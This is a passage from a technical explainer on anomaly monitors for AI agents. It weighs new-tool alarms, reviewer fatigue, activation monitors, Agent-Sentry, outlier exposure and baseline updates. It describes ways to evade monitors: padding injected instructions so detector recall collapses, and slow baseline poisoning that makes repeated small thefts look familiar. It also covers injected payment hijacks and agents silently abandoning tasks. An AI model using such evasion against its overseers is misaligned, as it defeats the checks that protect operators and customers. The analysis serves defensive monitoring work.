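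The rule also stops being useful when a miss is expensive enough compared with a review. In the same example, the runs without a new type include 40 harmful and about 85,914 harmless ones, so about one in 2,150 is harmful. If a miss costs more than about 2,150 reviews, the company should review every run.

A false alarm can disrupt a harmless agent's work as well as take up a reviewer's time. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends automatically revoking an agent's credentials when an anomaly is severe enough. If stopping a harmless agent this way does harm equivalent to 20 reviews, the break-even harm from a miss rises from the equivalent of 233 reviews to about 4,700. The guidance also recommends testing the procedure every quarter and giving staff a way to restore agents manually, which should limit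 the harm from each mistake.

### Reviewers and false alarms

The cost rule assumes that reviewers catch every harmful run they are shown, which Axelsson doubted. In 2000 he knew of no experiments on false alarms in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. They suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false, and in the example 99.6% of alarms are false.

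More recent evidence comes from coding agents that ask for permission before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, also from Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.6% of the new-type rule's alarms.

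A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the software website Hyrax, Anthropic's human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used this comparison with manual review to justify making an automatic classifier the default.

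If reviewers catch every harmful run they see, flagging breaks even when a miss is as bad as 233 reviews. If they catch only a share c, that number is divided by c, so it rises to about 1,700 at a catch rate of 13.6% and about 4,700 at 5%. Besides wasting five minutes, each false alarm may also make the reviewer less likely to notice the next harmful run.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in long-term data on how people review code written by AI agents, with commenting falling by 28% as approval rose. According to the paper, habituation is the most likely explanation, but the data can't rule out that some reviewers rationally checked less because the agents had earned their trust.

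Some reviewers also lack the information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved all actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the effects clear. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains. Alarms about new tools have a similar weakness, the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described.

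### Six tools or hundreds of commands

The rule flags far fewer benign calls when an agent has a fixed workflow. Suppose an agent that processes insurance claims has access to 40 tools but needs only six. In 10,000 benign calls, it uses each of the six many times and never uses the other 34. No tool appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next benign call uses a new tool is zero.

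The true rate might be slightly higher. If 0.03% of calls in harmless runs went to the other 34 tools, a sample of 10,000 independent calls would still have a 5% chance of including no calls to those tools. Even then, the rule would flag only 0.24% of harmless runs. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful and 60% of harmful runs use one of the 34 tools, one alarm in five would come from a harmful run. The rule would then be worth using if missing a harmful run were at least as bad as doing four needless reviews. If the agent had access only to the six familiar tools, the rule would never raise an alarm, so it would catch no harmful runs and create no reviews.

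Coding agents also use few tools, if tools are counted by name. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 recorded sessions by 43 developers. Claude Code used 54 tools in 142,388 calls, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used 31 in 290,122 calls. The three most common tools made up over 80% of Claude Code's calls and 95% of Codex's.

These totals cap the Good-Turing estimate. The top three tools occur many times, so at most 51 of Claude Code's tools and 28 of Codex's can have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that a call uses an unseen tool is therefore at most 0.036% for Claude Code and 0.010% for Codex. For Claude Code, the rule would raise an alarm in at most 0.9% of sessions of 25 calls, the median length in the study. But 1% of sessions had more than about 1,438 calls, and at that length the rule could raise an alarm in up to 40% of Claude Code sessions.

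The low alarm rate is possible because one general tool can do many different things. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 2 million tool calls from real coding sessions, and more than 45% were shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. In the data of Richards and colleagues, shell interaction made up 37.4%.

The builder could instead treat each program that a shell command runs as a separate type. Use is also concentrated in a few programs. Ten account for 88.4% of the 39,136 shell commands that *FACET* (2026) analyses from an agent's successful runs. But there can be many rare programs. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports more than 720 distinct commands in 11,255 runs on tasks designed to cover a wide variety of work. The commands include specialist tools such as kubeadm, which sets up clusters of servers.

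Even commands that run the same program can do different things. The program cat usually displays a file, but it can also create or overwrite one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts these two uses separately, and writing files with cat makes up 29.2% of the 153,496 commands it classifies as actions. A monitor that doesn't separate them would treat an agent's first use of cat to overwrite a file as familiar if the agent had already used cat to display files.

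*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) sorts 355,942 coding-agent actions into just six types. With categories this broad, a rule that flags new types would soon have nothing left to flag. The builder could instead treat every distinct command text as a type, but commands often contain file names and search terms, so many harmless commands would be flagged as new.

The table shows how this choice could affect the same coding agent, with 50 calls per run and 1 harmful run in 1,000. The number of types seen once and the share of harmful runs flagged are invented for illustration, and the other figures follow from them. Flagging breaks even when missing a harmful run is as bad as doing the number of reviews in the last column.

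| What counts as a type | Types seen once in 10,000 calls | Harmless runs flagged | Harmful runs flagged | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six broad categories | 0 | 0% | 0% | No alarms |
| Tool name | 3 | 1.5% | 10% | 149 |
| Program name | 30 | 14% | 60% | 233 |
| Full command text | 4,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 999 |

Defining types by tool name gives fewer false alarms per real one than defining them by program name, but it misses 90% of harmful runs, compared with 40% for program names. Using the full command text amounts to reviewing every run. AWS advises builders to choose measurements that suit each agent, since a coding agent and one that answers questions from documents normally behave very differently. The same advice applies to the list of types.

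### Harm that involves no new type

The 60% in these examples is assumed, and the rule's value depends heavily on it. The next table keeps the false-positive rate at 14% and the share of harmful runs at 1 in 1,000.

| Harmful runs that use an unseen type | Share of alarms that are real | Break-even cost of a miss, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.43% | 233 |
| 30% | 0.21% | 466 |
| 14% | 0.10% | 999 |

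At 14%, harmful runs are as likely as harmless ones to contain a new type, so the rule is no better than picking runs at random. Harmful runs of 50 calls could easily reach that figure by accident, because each has the same chance as any other run of including a harmless new type. The reviewer may then examine the new call, find nothing wrong with it and overlook the harmful one.

Two findings suggest that the true figure is often well below 60%. Zavrak found that attacks mostly change the content of calls, not which tools the agent uses. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions and forced changes to a shared code history. These made up about one in every 310 actions in ordinary development work, so a monitor trained on similar sessions would probably have seen such commands before.

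An agent can also fail by not doing something. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies "silent failures", in which an agent leaves its task incomplete without an error or crash. In its dataset, SILENT-Bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. A run counts as successful if the database ends in the correct state, however convincing the agent's final message is.

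Their monitor learns only from successful runs. Just before each action, it reads the agent's activations, the thousands of numbers that represent the language model's internal state. It compares them with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number in successful runs. The anomaly score of a step is

z = √(average of ((h − μ) / σ)²),

where h is the current value of each number. The score of a run is its highest step score, and the threshold is set so that the monitor flags 10% of successful runs. No failed run influences the model or the threshold.

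Naagarajan and Streif compared their monitor with several simpler methods. The main test used 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that succeeded in only 64 of them.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of internal activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls and text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Unseen pairs of consecutive tools, plus immediate repeats | 0.619 |
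| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |

The activations performed best, though counting the steps came fairly close. Some failures included visible tool errors, which make them easier to detect. On a separate pool of 73 failures and 62 successes without tool errors, the AUROC of the activations was only 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720).

Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to check whether any action had made the correct final state unreachable. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The others were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the task was still possible. In one, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change to a reservation.

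A new-type rule has nothing to flag in a run like this, since looking up a customer and handing over to a human are both routine. Giving up early can even make an alarm less likely. If 0.3% of calls are harmless but of a new type, an agent that quits after four calls has a 1.2% chance of making at least one such call, compared with 14% for an agent that finishes a 50-call task.

Naagarajan and Streif did not test a rule based only on unseen tools. Their closest method looks for unseen pairs of consecutive tools, but its score also includes immediate repeats, so its AUROC of 0.619 doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. In another failed run, the agent called a familiar tool for exchanging items but invented the order number. A check of action types would miss this because it ignores arguments such as the order number.

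Omissions are not always this common. When GPT-4.1 worked on telecom tasks in a newer version of the benchmark, 87.4% of its failures included an action that made the goal unreachable. The failures in SILENT-Bench are also mistakes by an agent trying to help, whereas an attacker who wants to steal money has to make the agent take an action. The study is good evidence that a new-type rule can miss many ordinary failures, but it doesn't show how often attacks use unseen tools.

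Monitoring activations doesn't solve the base-rate problem either. Naagarajan and Streif also combined activations with tool errors and the text measure, using a smaller set of runs. The combined monitor caught 63.2% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10%. Its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. At the rate of 1 in 1,000 used above, it would be about 0.6%, only slightly better than the 0.43% of the hypothetical new-type rule. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

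## Other ways to handle an unseen type

A rule that flags every new tool flags the assistant's first payment only because no benign run contains a payment. The alternatives either use information from outside those runs or change what happens when information is missing. Each relies on its own assumption and still misjudges some first uses.

### Borrowing history, checking permissions and staying silent

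agentnorm, an open-source Python library for monitoring agents, shows how badly a new-tool rule can fail when the agent itself is new. The published figures are its developer's own. They come mostly from synthetic data and generated attacks, plus tens of real runs from one deployment.

The library keeps five detectors separate, so an alarm shows what was unusual. The developer fitted them to one group of agents and tested them on benign runs from an agent outside that group.

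| Detector | What it flags | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Far more data than usual | 0% |
| Sequence | An unusual order of calls | 0% |
| Scope | Access to another customer's data | 0% |
| New tool | A tool the agent has never used | 100% |
| Rate | An unusual number of calls | 53.6% |

Every tool was new for this agent, so the new-tool detector flagged every run. The developer then changed how the detectors treat an agent without history, and the false alarms on these runs fell to zero. The library now uses other agents' history where their behaviour is comparable, checks permissions, which requires no history, and silences detectors it can't calibrate.

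Borrowing usually means blending an agent's own record with that of its peers. In a simple version,

estimated share = (own runs with the tool + k × peers' share) / (own runs + k),

where k sets how much weight the peers get. Suppose k is 20, payments occur in 5% of the peers' runs, and the monitor flags any tool with an estimated share below 1%. The office assistant has made no payments in 300 runs, so its estimate is 1/320, or 0.3%, and the monitor flags its first payment. After an upgrade, the assistant has no runs of its own. Its estimate is then 5%, and the same payment passes.

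Borrowing an estimate from an agent's peers is sensible if the peers do the same job. If an office assistant's peers are accounts assistants that pay invoices, their history makes its payments look ordinary even when it has been hijacked. If no peer has ever made a payment, the borrowed estimate is zero and doesn't help. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed framework for monitoring agents, requires a recognised authority to sign the list of each peer group's members, so that an agent can't claim to belong to a more permissive group.

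agentnorm's documentation is inconsistent about what it borrows. It lists the sequence and new-tool detectors among those that use other agents' history, but its example output marks both as uncalibrated for a new version. It is therefore unclear whether the library would compare an upgraded assistant's first payment with its peers' behaviour or ignore it.

Permission checks work from an agent's first run. The scope detector checks whether a call touches data from a customer other than the one the run is for. It found a real leak in the system the developer extracted the library from, where an agent working for one customer had returned another's data because it could set the customer's identity itself. But this check can't catch a theft through a tool the agent has permission to use. It also passes any call whose owner it can't identify, because the developer considers a false accusation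 worse than a miss.

Staying silent on an unseen type has the clearest drawback, because the monitor misses anomalies it would otherwise catch. For agents with history, the library caught 98.7% of runs into which the developer had planted three extra copies of normal calls, and every run with the same call ten times in a row. For a new agent version, it caught none of 1,000 runs with such extra or repeated calls.

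Calibration can also take longer than a version lasts. The developer splits a 1% false-alarm budget equally among the five detectors, so each gets 0.2%, and a threshold for that rate needs at least 500 benign runs. The documentation describes weekly version changes as normal. An assistant with 50 runs a day would have 350 runs before the next version, so it would never have enough to calibrate a threshold properly.

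### Answering "unknown"

Besides passing or refusing a payment, a monitor can label it "unknown" and leave the decision to a person or a slower check. In 1970, the pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow worked out that a classifier should use this third option, now called the reject option, when its best guess would do more harm on average than declining to decide.

For the first payment, let p be the chance of theft, M the loss from a theft, B the cost of refusing a genuine payment and A the cost of asking someone. If that person always decides correctly, the average costs are

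- pass: pM
- refuse: (1 − p)B
- ask: A

Asking is cheapest when p is between A/M and 1 − A/B. With M = $10,000, B = $50 and A = $5, that range is 0.05% to 90%. Such a wide range is useful because benign runs can't reveal p, and the builder only has to believe that p falls within it.

The range is much narrower if people often approve thefts. If they catch only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, asking costs A + 0.864pM on average and is the cheapest choice only when p is between 0.37% and 0.52%. Passing the payment is cheaper below that range, and refusing it is cheaper above. That catch rate comes from coding sessions with many prompts, so someone who sees one payment request a month may well catch a larger share of thefts.

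Chow's rule also needs reliable probabilities. It declines to classify an input when the classifier's confidence is low, but a classifier can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. For example, the sequence model tested by Abbasi and colleagues strongly favoured "attack" for harmless runs with unseen tools, so the rule would not have declined to classify them.

Open-set recognition addresses this second problem. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised it in 2013 as the task of recognising known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Their approach penalises a classifier for assigning a known class to regions far from any training example. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reviews open-set recognition together with several related fields.

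Rejecting distant inputs works for new tools only if the encoding places them far from the known ones, and encoding them as all-zero vectors does not do this.

Adding a reject option doesn't necessarily improve detection either. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that image classifiers with a reject option were worse at detecting images unlike their training data than classifiers that used their ordinary confidence scores. For an agent, the benefit comes from what happens after an action is labelled "unknown". If the label only adds the finished run to the analysts' usual queue, it is no different from flagging every new tool.

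### Judging what an action does

A slower check could be based on what the tool does. If someone labels each tool's effects when the company installs it, the check can allow a new tool that only reads internal data but hold a payment for a person to review.

This can remove many alarms. In the earlier log of 10,000 calls, 30 types occurred exactly once, so about 14% of harmless 50-call runs would contain a new type. If 24 of those 30 types only read internal data, the monitor needs to flag just 3% of harmless runs.

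The method assumes that the labels are correct and that harm depends on the kind of effect a tool has. An assistant that reads salary records for the wrong person changes nothing and sends nothing outside, so the monitor would allow a new tool that reads them. A general tool for running commands is hard to label because it can do almost anything.

An attacker may also be able to alter features that the monitor measures during a run. Abbasi and colleagues lengthened each planted instruction by 1,200 characters, because their detectors treated short replies from tools as a sign of attack. The combined regression's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence model's fell from 68.2% to zero. They did not test whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent. An attacker can't use this method to change a label that the company assigned at installation.

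A language model can also use the user's request as evidence. AlignmentCheck does this without any history of the tool. It ranked recorded attacks well, but most of its alerts would be false if attacks were rare.

### Tracing where the account number came from

*Agent-Sentry* uses a language model only when two faster checks can't decide. It traces each argument of a call to its source, such as the user's request or a file that an outsider could have written. Its classifier trains on labelled attacks as well as benign runs, so *Agent-Sentry* is not a benign-only monitor.

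For each action, the main version works as follows:

1. A classifier made of decision trees estimates the chance of an attack from 17 features, such as the share of arguments that come from untrusted sources. It allows the action below 33%, blocks it from 66% and otherwise calls it ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, an allowlist checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against those in earlier benign runs. It allows values that are on the list or that it can trace to a trusted source, unless the action has no arguments of a kind it can check.
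3. A language model judges whatever remains by comparing the action with the user's request and with short extracts from the untrusted sources.

In the paper's example, which is similar to the office assistant's invoice, a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the file contains an account number the agent has never used. Neither the classifier nor the allowlist can settle the case. The language model confirms that the user asked for a payment and checks whether the number comes from the bill itself or from an inserted command to use another account. It can't reliably detect a fake bill that looks just like a real one.

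The developers tested the system with seven agents. They first trained it on some tasks and tested it on others, using 5,380 runs of their own. They then trained it on all of those runs and tested it on 670 runs of older, hand-written tasks. They also tried a version with explicit rules instead of the decision trees.

| Test runs | Version | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
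| Developers' own tasks | Decision trees | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Developers' own tasks | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Older tasks | Decision trees | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Older tasks | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |

With decision trees, the false-positive rate rose from 3.6% to 35.6% on the older tasks. If 2% of runs were attacks, precision would fall from about 35% to 5%. The developers attribute the increase in false positives partly to unfamiliar sequences of tools and partly to user requests that rely on an untrusted file for details such as the account number. Only 126 of the older runs were benign, so the results for individual agents are imprecise.

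All of these failures happened with familiar tools. Each agent had a fixed list of tools, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new tool is added. The decision trees have some protection because they don't use the tool's name as a feature. But several of their features count sensitive arguments from a list of 21 names, including "recipient", "iban" and "amount". If a new payment tool named its arguments "payee" and "sum", those counts would be zero.

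The version with rules has a more obvious gap. Its published procedure allows an action when no rule applies, so a new tool passes unless it matches a rule derived from attacks. However, its developers write that the system treats new behaviour as ambiguous and sends it to the language model.

The language model on its own allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the whole system. With a prompt that the developers had not tuned, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The developers warn against relying on a language model alone, because attackers can manipulate it. In the main version, the model decides only 3.1% of actions, which also saves time because each judgement takes 1.2 seconds.

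### Training on invented anomalies

Builders without real attacks can train a monitor to separate benign runs from substitutes for attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues developed an influential version for images and text, which they called outlier exposure. It uses a large collection of unrelated real examples as outliers and trains the detector to minimise

loss on normal examples + λ × loss on outliers,

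where the second loss is high if the detector treats outliers as normal, and λ sets its weight. The anomalies in the test come from other datasets.

For a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using outliers from the web raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978. The method also reduced the house-number reversal described earlier, raising one generative model's AUROC from 0.158 to 0.758. But to catch 95% of the house numbers, that model would still have had to flag 86.9% of ordinary photographs.

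The choice of outliers made a large difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues created outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorised the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. In a separate comparison, artificial images from a generative network raised AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896, while further training on real images raised it to 0.972. Drawing outliers from 30 image classes instead of ten also helped, but using 50 added almost nothing.

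Outlier exposure assumes that real anomalies will share useful features with the chosen outliers, rather than that everything unfamiliar is suspicious. As with a reference distribution or dropout on tool inputs, the builder's choice of examples determines the verdict on a first payment, and the builder would make the same choice whether the payment settles an invoice or is a theft.

Training on a narrow set of anomalies can make a detector worse at catching dissimilar ones. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one class of real anomalies. In data on the misuse of radio frequencies, adding that class raised recall from almost zero to over 93% for the class itself and a similar one, but reduced recall by over 50% for two dissimilar classes.

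Detection got worse mainly when the training anomalies resembled normal data. With pictures of tops as normal data, training on shirts as anomalies made some very different items harder to detect. Training on sneakers made sandals, boots and bags easier to detect and changed little else. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) found a similar bias in a classifier trained on blue digits as anomalies. It learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly and failed to generalise to other colours.

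Newer methods use language models to create the anomalies. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) uses a language model to write programs that generate difficult cases close to normal data. On a thyroid disease dataset, training on these cases widened the gap between the scores of real anomalies and those of normal data. But the method avoids obvious outliers, so the result may have little relevance to an action as different as a first payment. Zhang and colleagues also stay close to normal behaviour, because they make negative examples by breaking regularities in benign workflows.

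What a model sees first may limit the outliers it can propose. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) found that a model shown normal images and asked for outliers proposed ones too close to those images to help with distant anomalies. The paper proposed starting from text and generating new images from it. A language model that reads only the assistant's past runs might similarly propose new misuses of search and read but none involving payments. Giving it the full tool list would help, and its general knowledge of fraud could suggest thefts that no benign run contains.

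### Adding reviewed types to the baseline

A company can also review a new type of action once and add it to the benign data. For example, the first payment raises an alarm, someone confirms the invoice, and the monitor then treats later payments as familiar instead of raising more alarms. In Dang's test of a firewall with replaced tools, this restored most of the legitimate work. Reviewing a type only once assumes that the reviewer is right and that one genuine payment is good evidence that the next is genuine too.

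A mistaken approval can affect every later run. Suppose an attacker attempts five thefts, and reviewers have an independent 13.6% chance of catching each one they see. If the monitor flags every payment, the chance that all five succeed is 0.864⁵, or 48%. If approving the first theft makes the monitor treat payments as familiar, reviewers never see the other four, and the chance that all five succeed is 86%.

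The initial training period carries the same risk. nabaos' *Anomaly Detection*, a documentation page from a small software project, lists attacks during "learning mode" among those the project's detector misses.

A narrower approval limits the damage. The company could approve payments only to the supplier on the invoice, so that the monitor still flags a payment to a new account. But the same value can be harmless in one run and harmful in another. *Agent-Sentry* gives the example of an email address that belongs to a genuine recipient in some tasks and is the attacker's chosen destination in others. A list of approved addresses must either include it and let the attack through, or exclude it and block the genuine emails. On the paper's own tasks, Progent, a system of explicit permission rules, blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs.

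Automatic updates can also let an attacker change the baseline gradually. Sharif calls this baseline poisoning and proposes comparing each agent's behaviour with its own over the last 24 hours and the last 90 days, and with that of a group of its peers. The proposal is an individual's draft that expired in October 2026, not an adopted standard, and it includes no experiments.

The longer window slows such an attack but doesn't stop it. Suppose the assistant makes 100 calls a day, and an attacker adds one small payment to each day's work. After one day, payments make up 1% of the 24-hour baseline. They make up 0.5% of the 90-day baseline after 45 days and 1% after 90 days. From then on, the two baselines match, but comparing the assistant with a peer group could still reveal the change, unless the attacker attacks the peers too.

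Builders also have to decide when a baseline is out of date. A rise in the share of flagged runs is a useful sign, but checking for one after every run makes false alarms more likely. In agentnorm's simulations, repeating an ordinary significance test after each run gave a false alarm within 10,000 runs in 34.9% of cases where nothing had changed. A test designed for continuous checking reduced this to 3.1%, but it was slow to detect real changes. When the flag rate doubled from 1% to 2% after 100 runs, the test typically needed another 879 runs to detect the increase.

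A deployment log can separate planned changes from unexplained ones. Sharif would require a signed record of every deployment, so that a sudden change in behaviour with no such record raises an alarm. The record can show that the company installed send_money, but not whether a later payment is genuine.

### Matching the method to the agent

How well these methods work depends partly on how predictable the agent's job is. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes a test of 656 runs by Claude models. Using clean runs as a baseline identified misbehaviour with 100% precision on well-defined tasks but failed on vague ones. In addition, 30% of misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs.

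The methods have been through different tests on different data, so the table is a judgement based on their assumptions and separate results.

| Method | Fixed workflow | Changing tool set | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow history, check permissions or stay silent | Permission checks work from the first run; the other two matter mainly after upgrades | Borrowing helps if similar agents already use the tool; frequent upgrades prolong the silence | Permission checks still help, but comparable agents are hard to find |
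| Answer "unknown" | Good fit, because new types are rare | Workable if someone reviews new tools when they arrive | Too many questions for people, so it needs a slower automatic check |
| Judge by effect or by the user's request | Good fit, because there are few tools to label | Good fit if someone labels each tool at installation | Most promising, but many alerts may be false |
| Train on invented anomalies | Useful if the examples cover plausible misuse | Can cause false alarms when the company starts using a tool that the examples treated as anomalous | Weak, because no set of examples covers enough behaviour |
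| Add reviewed types to the baseline | Good fit, because the baseline soon settles | Necessary, with approvals limited to particular uses | Risky, because the baseline keeps growing and makes more harmful actions look familiar |
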